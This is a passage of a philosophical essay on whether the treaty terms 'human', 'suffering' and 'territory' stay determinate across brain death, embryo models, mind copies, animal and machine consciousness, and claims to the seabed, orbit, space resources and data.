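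They did rely on one scientific claim, that the brain keeps the body working as a whole and the body soon fails without it. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on Clinton's article, describes how this claim collapsed while the drafting body tried to revise the act between 2020 and 2023. Biological life can continue for years after a diagnosis of brain death. Doctors also can't reliably test every function of the brain, although the act requires all of them to have stopped. One proposal would have replaced that standard with permanent coma and the permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and brainstem reflexes. According to NYU Langone, a survey of 41 organisations found that most medical ones wanted the law to match medical standards. Two Catholic bodies, NCBC and USCCB (2023), objected that the new wording meant "partial brain death". The drafters paused the work indefinitely in 2023,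 still hoping that "mid-level principles will become apparent".

Families and ethicists still disagree about the boundary between life and death. *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny* (Ma, 2026) reports that the parents of a two-year-old girl sued to stop a hospital from checking whether she was brain dead. *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (Stein, 2026) describes new guidelines for retrieving organs while keeping blood flowing through them. Surgeons are supposed to take vital organs only from the dead, and keeping blood moving is awkward when the donor counts as dead because circulation has stopped permanently.

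The change seems to have involved a decision as well as discoveries. Researchers discovered that a heart can keep beating after the brain has stopped working, and later that a body can go on like this for years. Neither finding determined whether the patient was dead. This fits LaPorte's view that scientists often find several candidates for an old word and then choose one. The element of choice is especially clear in New Jersey, where, as *An Investigation into the Public’s Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* explains, people can refuse the brain criterion on religious grounds. Two patients there in the same physical condition can therefore differ in whether they are legally dead, which would be strange if this were a biological fact.

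Someone who believes in discovery could answer that the death of an organism is a plain biological fact, and that lawmakers got it wrong because they wanted organs for transplant and free hospital beds. This position is coherent, and some physicians do want to abandon brain death. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* reports that some legal scholars have recommended keeping it as an acknowledged legal fiction that gives everyone a clear line. But if "dead" has different meanings in law and biology, whoever enforces an old agreement must still find out which meaning the signatories used.

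### Embryos without an egg

The cloned embryos in *Quintavalle* began as eggs, but scientists can now grow structures that resemble early embryos directly from stem cells. The review *Human stem cell-based embryo models* reports that, because these embryo models have limited potential to develop, current guidelines broadly agree that they are not human embryos, biologically or legally. Most countries take this position, but Australian legislation treats some models as equivalent to embryos, and the Dutch Health Council has proposed doing the same.

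Regulators have tried to leave room for change. Japan's 2026 guidelines treat current embryo models as distinct from embryos and forbid their use for reproduction, but allow for revision as the science advances (Kamisato and Akutsu 2026, *Balancing flexibility and ethical oversight*). The International Society for Stem Cell Research revised its guidelines in 2025. Lewis and Holm (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, find them clearer than before, but still ambiguous about what separates embryo models from other three-dimensional tissues.

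The most direct way to test an embryo model's developmental potential, meaning whether it could become a baby, is to put it in a womb, which the Japanese rules forbid. Potential also depends on technique, so a better growth medium might turn a structure that isn't an embryo into one that is. *Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models* recommends considering potential together with the stage of development, the integrity of tissues and organs, and the capacity to form neural circuits. Researchers can investigate each of these, but someone has to decide how much of each is enough.

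### Is the copy the same woman?

A separate question is whether the copied woman is the woman who was scanned. Philosophers look for a criterion of personal identity, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes as the necessary and sufficient conditions for a person to survive. On psychological accounts, people survive if their memories, intentions and character continue in the right way. On biological accounts, each of us is an animal and survives only while that animal lives. The copy seems to be the same woman on a psychological account but not on a biological one. The opposite may be true of a patient whose body outlives the brain.

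Psychological accounts have a problem when there is more than one candidate. Suppose the scanner destroys the woman, W, and two computers start running copies, A and B. If A is W and B is W, then A is B. But A could be learning Portuguese while B is asleep, so they are two people. At least one of them isn't W, even though both continue her memories equally well.

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought such questions can be empty. The course notes *What Matters in Survival* compare them to asking what happened to a political party that split. Once you know which members joined which faction, you know everything, and calling one faction the original party is only a way of describing it. Parfit attacked the belief that the question "Would it be me?" must always have an answer, though he admitted he could only make this belief seem implausible, not disprove it. He also attacked the belief that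 without an answer we can't settle important questions about survival, memory and responsibility.

In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit imagines a machine on Earth that destroys his brain and body while recording the state of every cell, and sends the data to Mars, where another machine builds a replica. He defended the view that the continuation of memory, character and the like is what it is rational to care about, so being replaced by a replica is "about as good as ordinary survival". Parfit (1987) admitted that he would find this claim hard to believe, and many people would reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* notes that I seem to be justified in having a special concern for some future person only if that person will be me.

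The enforcer doesn't need to settle this dispute to apply the right to leave. The two powers gave the right to every human, so the copy doesn't have to be the same person as anyone else to have it. Identity would matter more for other clauses, such as those on who owns the woman's house or who must serve her prison sentence. On Parfit's approach, the enforcer would ask what each clause is meant to protect and whether the copy has it. That works well for the right to leave, if the copy understands where she is and wants to go. It works less well for the house, because A and B can't both own it outright and no fact about their memories gives either a better claim.

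If the original woman died in the scanner, her copy can also argue that she is the same woman who was entitled to leave that morning. The owner of the computer would then have to explain how she had lost that right by the afternoon. The owner could reply that she is still the same person but no longer human, much as someone can stop being a citizen. This reply is consistent, but it concedes that the clause may let a power keep a person against her will.

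### What could still settle it

An enforcer who follows science can say a good deal about descent, but only after establishing that "human" named the species. An enforcer who keeps the original meaning fixed would probably reach the same answer for the copy, but would have more difficulty with a comatose patient if the powers had signed in 1958, because they would have to decide whether breathing was part of what "alive" meant or only a sign of it. Translating the concept mathematically is no better, since a method like de Blanc's might return a fraction. Enforcers who look to the clause's purpose or ask stored delegates can give an answer even if the word has no sharp boundary, because they can choose the sense that suits the clause. A continuing authority can also choose, as the Harvard committee did, but by 2023 its American successors could not agree on a new rule even though they shared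 a legal system.

A discovery could still help if it showed that one sense of "human" explains the others. The claim that the brain holds the body together would have done this. If it had been true, the person and the organism would have died at nearly the same time, leaving less to decide. For copies, a similar discovery would be that only a living organism can have a mind. The copied woman would then not be human in any sense except perhaps a legal one, and the enforcer could leave the computer where it was. If copies do have minds, further research would only confirm that persons and organisms can exist separately, and the enforcer would have to choose between these two senses of "human".

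The philosopher Elizabeth Linehan, replying to Veatch, argued that it is worse to treat a living human as a corpse than to treat a corpse as a living human. Similar reasoning favours releasing the copy while there is doubt, because wrongly keeping her could imprison a person for as long as the computer runs, whereas wrongly releasing her would deprive the owner of some property. This reasoning is harder to accept if it would also require releasing ten million other copies.

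## Does "suffering" have a definite meaning for unfamiliar minds?

When the agreement was signed, everyone knew that people suffer, and hardly anyone doubted that dogs do. The strange mind is a harder case because people can observe only that it makes sacrifices to avoid certain states. If there is a fact about whether it suffers in those states, the enforcer can act on the probability that it does while scientists investigate. If there is no such fact, the enforcer needs a rule for such cases before it can apply the ban, and the two powers never wrote one.

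### What usually comes together

When someone touches a hot stove, nerves signal damage and the hand jerks back. The burn also feels bad, and the person wants the feeling to stop. The signal, the unpleasantness and the wish nearly always occur together in people, so the signatories could write "suffering" without saying which of the three they meant.

Motivation can occur without feeling. *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals* (Birch, 2022) cites an experiment in which larger sums of money motivated people more, even when the amounts appeared too briefly for them to notice. A computer program that learns from rewards also assigns values to outcomes, and few people think it feels anything. An unfamiliar mind's avoidance of something is therefore fairly weak evidence that it suffers.

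Brain damage seems to produce the opposite separation. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia may smile or laugh when a doctor pricks them hard enough to draw blood, and then offer another part of the body. *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) reviews the case reports. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six patients who neither groaned nor got angry when the researchers pinched them, squeezed their tendons or applied painful heat. Three of them also took a test with an electric current. On average they called it painful at 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people. But the gap between the level they called painful and the level they called intolerable was more than 600 per cent greater than in the healthy people. A patient in an earlier report said of a painful stimulus that "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me".

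The philosopher Nikola Grahek concluded that people with pain asymbolia feel pain without its painfulness. Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, argues instead that they have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies, so the condition reveals something about the patients rather than about the nature of pain. Both philosophers accept that the patients feel pain, but they disagree about what is missing.

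Griffith and Kind doubt that it is pain. Many of the patients had trouble understanding speech. Two said they remembered someone inflicting the pain but had not felt it, and two others insisted that a pinprick did not hurt even when it drew blood. Duval and Klein (2025) reply that some patients had no language problems and did describe pain, and that people on morphine often report pain that no longer bothers them. The evidence that pain can occur without distress is reasonably good, but it is a weak basis for saying exactly where one ends and the other begins.

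Neither avoidance nor a report of pain is therefore enough to establish suffering under the treaty. The two powers most likely cared about states that feel bad to whoever is in them, and nobody can observe how a state feels to the strange mind.

### The light is on or off

Many people find it obvious that a being either has experiences or has none. Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies* (2017), compares consciousness to a light, which can be dim but is still either on or off.

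Simon also argues that there are no borderline cases of consciousness. When a case is borderline, a competent speaker can see why from a good enough description of it. For example, anyone who hears that a man is 5 feet 10 inches tall can see why he is neither clearly tall nor clearly not. But Simon thinks that even with a complete physical description of a brain, we can still conceive of what philosophers call a zombie, a being that fits the description and has no experience. So the description can't show anybody that a being that fits it is a borderline case of consciousness.

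Michael Antony had reached a similar conclusion in *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008). We can imagine a borderline case of baldness by taking away hairs one by one, but Antony found nothing we could vary in the same way to imagine a borderline case of consciousness. He ruled out having a point of view because it already implies being conscious, and brain structure because it isn't part of the ordinary concept.

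If they are right, scientists can help the enforcer by finding out which processes accompany experience in people and then looking for the same or similar processes in the unfamiliar mind. Each discovery should improve the enforcer's estimate of whether that mind is conscious, even if the enforcer never becomes certain. But the treaty uses the word "suffering", not "consciousness", and Simon accepts that it can be vague whether an experience is a pain or a tickle. So it might be vague whether a mind suffers even if it definitely has experiences.

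### A concept made for humans

Papineau, in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?* (2003), imagines a "silicon doppelganger", a being organised exactly like a person but built from different chemistry. Suppose scientists find that human pain always comes with a certain physical process, P, and with a certain pattern of organisation, S, which P implements. The double has S but not P. If you prick it with a pin and ask whether it hurts, it will say yes whether or not it feels anything, because S controls what it says. Studying more people won't show whether the double feels pain either, since P and S always occur together in people.

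Papineau thinks there is no fact about whether the double feels pain. People formed the concept of pain from human cases, which have both properties, and nothing in the concept selects one of them. He compares it to an Inuit word for whale oil when a petroleum product that looked and worked the same first arrived. Nothing in earlier usage settled whether the word covered the new product, so the question had no answer.

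The comparison seems wrong to most people, because we want to know whether the double is really in pain, not how to use a word. Papineau thinks this is because we can't help imagining pain as something beyond any physical process or pattern. He is a materialist, so he thinks no such extra thing exists. Someone who believes it does exist has no reason to accept his conclusion.

Birch considers what this would mean for animals. In humans, consciousness is correlated with both a mechanism in the neocortex, a brain region found only in mammals, and the function this mechanism performs, which might be making information available throughout the brain. Birds, fish, octopuses and perhaps machines could perform the same function by other means. If it is indeterminate whether "conscious" refers to the mechanism or the function, it is also indeterminate whether these animals and machines are conscious.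 The philosopher Nicholas Shea has suggested resolving this by taking the concept to refer to whichever property explains the predictions we make with it, such as that people tend to remember what they consciously saw. Birch answers that in humans the mechanism and the function explain these predictions equally well, at different levels of detail.

Eric Schwitzgebel defends a different kind of indeterminacy, about how much of a property is enough. He argues that consciousness has borderline cases. The alternatives are that nothing is conscious, that everything is, or that there is a sharp line somewhere. He finds the first two hard to believe. A sharp line would have to fall between, say, two nearly identical species of toad, although the abilities that seem relevant vary gradually between species and as a foetus develops.

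Schwitzgebel grants that nobody can imagine what a borderline state of consciousness would be like, but he replies that the a question about what it is like demands something definite of a state that isn't definitely like anything. We may also understand consciousness poorly, as people in 1500 did gold. This is a good answer to Antony and Simon, who both infer a sharp boundary in the world from a limit on what we can conceive. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel adds that machines may make borderline cases common. An AI system could make information available to some of its parts and not others, which might leave it neither determinately conscious nor determinately not.

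### If the boundary is partly chosen

Illusionists think that both sides have misdescribed what they are looking for. On their view, experience has no private inner quality that only its owner can know. We believe it does because the brain monitors its own reactions and represents them in a simplified way. The philosopher Galen Strawson objects that if illusionists were right, there would be no suffering and nobody would ever have caused anyone pain. Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, replies that biologists who gave up the idea of a vital force did not deny that people were alive. He likewise holds that pain is real, but that it consists of a huge cluster of bodily, psychological and behavioural reactions.

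Frankish expects this to make ethical decisions easier. It would help an enforcer in one respect, since everything relevant about the strange mind could in principle be discovered. But that mind has some of the reactions that make up human pain and lacks others, and someone has to decide which ones matter.

Brian Tomasik's *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014) treats "pain experience" as a label for a set of responses to harmful things. Tomasik therefore thinks people should describe what insects' nervous systems do instead of answering yes or no when asked whether insects feel pain. In his view, anyone who then values some of these processes more than others is partly projecting their own concerns. He still thinks it makes sense to speak of uncertainty, because the processing that matters most is deep inside the animal and hard to inspect.

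In *Phenomenal consciousness and moral status*, Gough proposes that a being's moral status partly determines whether it is conscious. An enforcer could hardly use this proposal, because the two powers would disagree about the strange mind's moral status for the same reasons they disagree about its suffering.

The enforcer can ignore at least one dispute, the one between illusionists and materialists who call consciousness real. Brown and Papineau point out in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter* that the two sides agree about everything that exists and differ only over what something must have to count as "consciousness".

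Even if Papineau or the illusionists are right, neuroscience can show which mechanisms and functions the strange mind has. But once that work is done, the enforcer would still have to decide whether those mechanisms and functions count as suffering.

### Acting without an answer

Birch considers four rules for beings whose consciousness is indeterminate. The most permissive lets people treat such a being as conscious or not, as long as they are consistent. The other three require people to treat it as conscious wherever it might suffer, but differ on what to do when its interests conflict with those of a definitely conscious being. One treats the two beings alike, another always puts the definitely conscious being first, and the last gives that being's interests some extra weight.

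Birch finds all four troubling. If birds one day evolved philosophers who formed a concept of consciousness from their own experience, the reasoning behind most of these rules would let them discount the interests of mammals, whose brains work differently. The same reasoning would let the strange mind discount the interests of the delegates.

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch sets out a framework that governments could use now. He defines sentience as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A being is a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if there is enough evidence to identify risks to the being and design precautions. Panels of ordinary citizens, advised by experts, then judge which precautions are proportionate to the risk, so candidates don't automatically get full protection.

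Evidence of this kind exists for octopuses. Birch's 2022 paper describes a study in which Crook injected acetic acid into pygmy octopuses. The octopuses groomed the injured spot until a local anaesthetic took effect, avoided chambers where they had been injured, and later preferred chambers where they had received the anaesthetic. An enforcer could test whether the unfamiliar mind also learns to seek relief, which would be more informative than avoidance alone.

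Such tests are harder to interpret with language models, because the models have learned from large amounts of human writing about pain. A system trained this way can reproduce the behaviour that people treat as a sign of feeling, whether or not it feels anything, which Birch calls the gaming problem.

In 2024 Keeling, Street and colleagues, including Birch, told models to maximise points in a game where the highest-scoring option came with a stated amount of pain, or another option came with pleasure. Several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly gave up points once the stated intensity passed a threshold. Others avoided any pain, however mild. In 2025 Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung compared the preferences models stated with the choices they made in a virtual environment. The two often matched, but the models' answers to a welfare questionnaire changed when the researchers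 altered the prompts in ways that should not have mattered.

In April 2026 researchers at Anthropic found patterns inside the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions such as fear and calm. When they artificially strengthened some of these patterns, the model's preferences changed. This avoids part of the gaming problem, because the patterns affect what the model does as well as what it says. But it is still evidence about function, and the researchers did not claim that the model feels anything.

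Anthropic nevertheless took an easy precaution in August 2025 by giving some of its models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. The essay *No ghost in the machine* criticises the more ambitious plan of finding out which AI systems are conscious and then protecting them. It predicts that research will answer some questions about machine consciousness and that others will turn out not to be real questions.

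### Weighing by degree or by probability

Many people first think an uncertain case should count, but less than a clear one. An enforcer could do this in two ways, which sometimes give different results.

Suppose a day of severe human suffering counts as 100 units. Under a degree rule, the enforcer lists ten features of human suffering, such as seeking relief and lasting effects on mood, and counts 10 units for each one that a being has. Under a probability rule, the enforcer assumes that a being either suffers fully or not at all, and multiplies 100 by the chance that it suffers. This enforcer thinks living nerve cells are probably necessary for feeling.

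| Being | Features present | Weight by degree | Chance that it suffers | Weight by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon double of a person | 10 of 10 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Simple worm | 2 of 10 | 20 | 40% | 40 |
| Strange mind | 3 of 10 | 30 | 5% | 5 |

If the owner of the strange mind would lose 12 units a day by leaving it alone, the degree rule requires the owner to stop and the probability rule allows the owner to continue. If the enforcer could protect only one of the three beings, it would protect the double under the degree rule and the worm under the probability rule.

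The two rules can differ on the value of a test even when they give the same weight. Suppose the strange mind's weight is 30 under both rules and stopping would mean a loss of 40, so both let the owner continue. Someone then offers a test that would show for certain whether the mind suffers. Under the probability rule, there is a 30 per cent chance that the test prevents a harm of 100 at a loss of 40, so it is worth up to 0.3 × (100 − 40) = 18 units. Under the degree rule, it is worth nothing, because the enforcer already knows that the mind has three features out of ten.

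Each rule is hard to reconcile with a view described above. Assigning a probability to suffering assumes there is a fact about whether the mind suffers. Degrees suit Schwitzgebel's borderline cases better than Papineau's silicon double, which has all of one property and none of the other. *The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020) adds that animal minds resemble ours in some respects and not in others, and that it makes no sense to call their states conscious "to some degree". The ten features in the example are equally important only because the enforcer decided they should be.

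The degree rule also confuses whether a being suffers with how much it suffers. A being that has only three of the features might still suffer intensely. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, kept these questions apart in a 2017 report by considering which beings might be conscious but setting aside how much each of them matters.

An enforcer who isn't sure whether there is a fact could average the two rules. With even odds, the strange mind in the table gets (30 + 5) / 2 = 17.5 units, which is more than 12, so the owner would have to stop. This assumes that a unit means the same under both rules, which nobody has shown.

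### What would settle it

If experience is something beyond physical processes and their organisation, as dualists believe, then "suffering" probably refers to something definite, and Papineau's argument fails. Experiments can't easily test this. Surgeons could replace the pain mechanisms in someone's brain with silicon parts organised in the same way, but Papineau points out that the patient would say "yes, that hurts" whether or not the pain was still there.

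Other findings would narrow the disagreement. If consciousness began with an abrupt change across the whole brain in every species and every foetus, Schwitzgebel would lose the main reason for expecting borderline cases. If only something very like a neocortex could do what the neocortex does, the mechanism and the function would always occur together, and it would no longer matter which of them "conscious" refers to.

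The enforcer may be able to decide some cases without any of this, much as Field's account of "mass" left only some ships in doubt. If the strange mind lacked every property that "suffering" might plausibly refer to, it would not be suffering on any of these views, and if it had them all, it would be suffering on every one. The dispute affects only minds with some but not all of these properties, although there may be a great many of them.

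## Can territory and property be extended to space and computation?

Of the three doubtful words in the two powers' agreement, "territory" has the best-documented record of surviving unforeseen changes. Over the past century, governments and judges have had to decide whether it includes the seabed, orbit and computer networks, and they have begun to ask what happens to it when the land is submerged. If people can always extend the word gradually, an enforcer might never face anything as sudden as an ontological crisis.

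On land, "territory" combines a location that can be mapped, a state's right to make and enforce laws there, and its ability to exclude outsiders, as a landowner can on a smaller scale. In space and computation, these features do not all occur together, so anyone who extends the word has to choose which of them to keep.

### A reservation about Bulgaria

In 1973 Turkey began licensing companies to look for oil under parts of the Aegean that Greece considered its own. The two countries disagreed over the continental shelf, the seabed that continues a country's land under the sea, where that country alone may exploit the oil and minerals. Greece sued in 1976 under a 1928 treaty whose parties had agreed to take their disputes to court. But Greece had excluded "disputes relating to the territorial status of Greece" when it joined the treaty in 1931, and Turkey relied on that exclusion.

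Greece answered that the very idea of a continental shelf was unknown in 1931. Its government had been worried about Bulgaria, which had lost its Aegean coast after the First World War and might try to get it back. Greece still lost, in the International Court of Justice's *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf Case* (1978). The judges accepted the story about Bulgaria but held that "territorial status" was a generic term, so they presumed that its meaning would follow the law as it developed. (The Court later used this presumption for "commerce" on the San Juan.)

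The judges also found Greece's position inconsistent. Greece could bring the case only by reading "rights" in the 1928 treaty to include continental shelf rights, which nobody had thought of at the time. Some of the islands on which it based its claim had even belonged to Italy until 1947. The judges saw no reason why the meaning of "rights" could expand over time but that of "territorial status" could not.

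The International Court of Justice held that a dispute about the continental shelf relates to territorial status, because rights over the shelf are "an automatic adjunct" of sovereignty over the land beside it. It did not hold that the shelf itself is territory. Because the Court read Greece's own words in this wider sense, it found, by 12 votes to 2, that it had no jurisdiction to hear Greece's case.

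Greece had cited an arbitrator's ruling that an oil concession granted in Abu Dhabi in 1939 did not include the continental shelf. The judges replied that someone who transfers valuable property presumably means to transfer only what they have at the time, while a state that excludes a whole category of disputes means to exclude whatever that category comes to include. The two powers' agreement both divides property and bans a category of conduct. By the judges' reasoning, "territory" might keep its old extent in the clause that divides resources and grow in the clause that forbids suffering.

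### Chickens under the flight path

English common law held that whoever owns the soil owns everything above it, up to the heavens. This caused few problems while nobody could get up there. But the column of space above a farm sweeps across the sky as the Earth turns, so taken literally, the rule would give a landowner near the equator part of the Moon for about two minutes whenever it passed directly overhead.

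The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the rule in *United States v. Causby* (1946), a case about a chicken farm in North Carolina. From May 1942, American bombers and fighters used an airport next to the Causby family's 2.8 acres, and the approved landing path passed 67 feet above their house. Frightened chickens flew into the walls and died, as many as ten in a day and about 150 in all. The family lost sleep and gave up the business. Justice William Douglas wrote that the old doctrine "has no place in the modern world", because it would expose every transcontinental flight to countless trespass suits.

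The Causbys won anyway. The Court also rejected the government's argument that landowners don't own air they haven't built in. It reasoned that nobody could put up a house or plant a tree without controlling the "immediate reaches" above the ground, so a landowner owns at least as much of that space as they can use with the land. If flights are low and frequent enough to interfere directly with that use, the government has taken property and has to pay for it. The Court declined to decide exactly how high the owner's space goes.

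By then Congress had already claimed "complete and exclusive national sovereignty" over the air above the country, so rights to the air above the farm were divided. The United States had jurisdiction over all of it, the public could fly through the higher part, and the Causbys could exclude others only near the ground. The Court divided these rights fairly easily because it knew what a farmer needs air for. The old maxim alone would have given the judges no reason to stop at any height.

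### Above the equator

No one has settled how high a country's airspace goes or where outer space begins above it. Different rules apply in outer space. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids any country to appropriate outer space, whether by claiming sovereignty over it, by using or occupying it, or in some other way, but the treaty doesn't define outer space.

Eight countries on the equator tried to use that gap. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth in the time the Earth takes to turn once, so it stays above one spot, which makes this geostationary orbit valuable for communications. In the *Declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries* (1976), signed in Bogotá, delegates from Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya and others declared that the orbit exists only because of the Earth's gravity and is therefore not part of outer space.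 They claimed that each segment belonged to the country below it and that keeping a satellite there required that country's permission. They also complained that rich countries' satellites already amounted to a "technological partition" of the orbit, which they considered a form of appropriation.

The complaint about partition was fair, but the argument from gravity was weaker. Every other orbit around the Earth also depends on gravity, and according to *SPS International Agreements* the equatorial states claimed only this one. In 1977 they stated formally that they weren't bound by an international conference's decisions about where satellites could go above them. This statement made little difference. In a statement that the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, published with the results of a 2015 conference, 17 states, including the United States, Japan and Germany, still refused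 to recognise the claims.

Claims to the continental shelf began in much the same way. In 1945 President Truman announced that the United States regarded the resources of its shelf as its own. Other coastal states made similar claims, and by 1958 there was a convention on the shelf. Both the shelf and the orbit have some physical connection to a country's land. A lawyer who knew only the word "territory" could hardly have predicted that one claim would succeed and the other fail. The outcomes probably differed because dozens of coastal countries gained by recognising one another's shelves, whereas only a few countries could gain from the orbit, and the countries with satellites stood to lose. If each extension of a word depends on which countries benefit, an enforcer can't rely on steady extension to find out what the word covers.

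### Taking without claiming

No state can own the Moon, but some national laws let companies own what they extract from it, such as ice. In 2015, Congress added a section to the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* that gives American citizens the right to own and sell any space resource they obtain commercially, as far as the country's international obligations allow. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020), a set of principles for exploring the Moon and beyond, affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation".

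Defenders often compare owning extracted space resources to fishing, where a crew owns its catch without owning the sea. The comparison works for a company that takes a few tonnes of ice from a large crater, but works poorly for one that grinds up a small asteroid, because nothing remains for others to use. Critics also worry about the wording of the American law. An article in The Space Review points out that it defines a space resource as any non-living resource in place in outer space, which would include land. But the law grants ownership only of what someone has "obtained", and it would be hard to argue that a miner obtains land just by standing on it.

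Safety zones raise a more practical worry. Under the Accords, a country that runs an operation on the Moon announces the area in which others could interfere with it, and other signatories agree to give notice and coordinate before they work there. The zones end when the operation does, and the signatories promise to respect free access to all areas. Yet if a mine runs over the best ice for a hundred years, its operator will have come close to excluding others for that whole time without anyone claiming territory.

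Neither the text of Article II nor the treaty's parties have resolved this. A UN working group has been drafting principles on space resources, and its *Updated Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities* separates points of apparent agreement from possible additions. The additions included a sentence saying that extraction isn't inherently appropriation, with rival wordings in square brackets, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025). At the subcommittee session in 2026, the Czech delegate insisted that non-appropriation and the sharing of benefits must stay central to any rules. The group agreed to hold up to six more meetings before the next session, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*.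 The first was due on September 24th, according to Ünüvar's *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (2026).

More countries are signing the Accords. *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (Shaw, 2026) reports that Uzbekistan became the 77th at a ceremony in Samarkand on October 19th, 2026. Under the Vienna rules, later practice can settle what a treaty means if it shows that the parties agree. Seventy-seven signatures on a political commitment don't show that, since the Outer Space Treaty had 109 parties by 2020 and dozens of them have not signed the Accords. But as signatures accumulate each year, it becomes harder for anyone to start treating extraction as illegal.

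### Where is a file?

Lawyers first extended territory to computers through the location of the hardware. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which international experts set out how existing law applies to cyber operations, treats a state as sovereign over the cables, servers and people on its soil, so jurisdiction still follows from location. It denies that any state can claim cyberspace itself. This approach is harder to apply to data. Most of the experts thought that data are not an "object" under the laws of war, because nobody can see or touch them, so an army that wiped a civilian archive might not have attacked a civilian object. Governments also disagree about how far sovereignty protects a network. In 2018 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said he could find no specific rule against violating another country's sovereignty by cyber operations, beyond the existing ban on intervening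 in its affairs.

Location can be an awkward test of legal authority over data, as American courts and legislators found. In 2013 prosecutors obtained a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft kept on a server in Dublin. An appeals court ruled in 2016 that the warrant did not cover data stored in Ireland. Two years later Congress replaced the test of location with one of control by passing the CLOUD Act, which requires providers to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data are stored.

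A treaty lets Estonia exclude others from a site outside its own territory. Estonia keeps copies of important state records in a data centre in Luxembourg, so that the government could carry on if an attack or invasion destroyed the originals. Under an agreement the two countries signed in June 2017, Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's consent, and nobody may search or seize what is there. This "data embassy", like an ordinary embassy, stands on the host's territory, and Estonia has only the right to keep the host out.

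Property law also kept exclusion when it expanded to cover digital assets. English judges used to divide personal property into things a person can physically possess, such as a bag of gold, and rights a person can enforce in court, such as a debt. In 1885 Lord Justice Fry said there was no third kind. A bitcoin fits neither category, because nobody can hold it and nobody owes it to anyone. Britain's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 provides that a thing may be property even if it fits neither, but leaves judges to decide which things qualify. The Law Commission, which proposed the change, had stressed that one person's use of such an asset prevents another's. If Alice spends a bitcoin, Bob can't spend it too, whereas he can copy an ordinary file and leave hers untouched.

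That left the question of where a bitcoin is. In *Ion Science v Persons Unknown* (2020), an English judge provisionally accepted that it is wherever its owner is domiciled. This reverses the approach to land, where the property's location helps determine whose law applies to the owner.

A data centre in orbit is outside any state's territory. In November 2025 the American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 processor, and others plan much larger systems. As of 2026 no treaty deals specifically with such machines, so they fall under the general rule in Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty. The state that registers an object keeps jurisdiction and control over it in space, and launching the object doesn't change who owns it. Some laws also apply according to where a company is established, rather than where its machines are. European data protection law covers a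 business established in the EU even if it processes the data elsewhere, so the business could not escape that law just by launching its servers into space.

### When the land goes

Sea-level rise also tests the meaning of "territory", because the location itself may vanish. A small, isolated, inhabited island can give its state exclusive rights to fish and minerals within 200 nautical miles, an area of about 430,000 square kilometres, or slightly less than Sweden. States traditionally measured this zone from the low-water line on the coast. If the line moves, the zone might move with it, and if the island disappears, the state might lose the zone entirely.

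In its advisory opinion on climate change of July 23rd, 2025, the ICJ said that states don't have to update the charts and coordinates of their maritime zones once they have properly established them. It added that if an existing state loses one of the elements that make it a state, this "would not necessarily entail the loss of its statehood". The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its study of the subject the same year and also favoured keeping existing maritime zones and presuming that states affected by sea-level rise continue to exist. Australia had already promised Tuvalu, in a 2023 treaty, to keep recognising it as a state however far the sea rises.

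The Holy See offers some precedent for a sovereign without land. It lost the Papal States in 1870 and had no territory until 1929, but it kept exchanging ambassadors. Still, "not necessarily" is a cautious phrase, and no court has yet had to rule on a country that is entirely under water and whose citizens all live elsewhere.

In 1978 the Court justified rights over the seabed by the principle that "the land dominates the sea". Under the 2025 approach, a state may keep its rights over the sea after losing the land that gave rise to them. Most people would call both results sensible, but the reason for the earlier extension doesn't support the later one. In the later case, the lawyers wanted to protect vulnerable countries and keep boundaries stable, so they kept jurisdiction and the right to exclude others, but replaced the actual coast with a map of where it used to be. This should worry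 anyone who hopes that small steps preserve a concept, because each step can be reasonable and the first and last things the word covers can still have little else in common.

### The computation on the border

The two powers' agreement forbids each to cause suffering in its territory. Suppose a computation that causes suffering runs on machines split equally between the east and the west. The company that operates the machines is registered in the east and is subject to eastern law. The whole system depends on one control server in a western government building that no easterner may enter. Whoever runs that server can stop the computation or lock everyone else out.

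| What the enforcer takes "territory" to mean | Where the suffering happens |
|---|---|
| Location of the machines | East and west |
| Jurisdiction over the operator | East |
| Power to exclude others | West |

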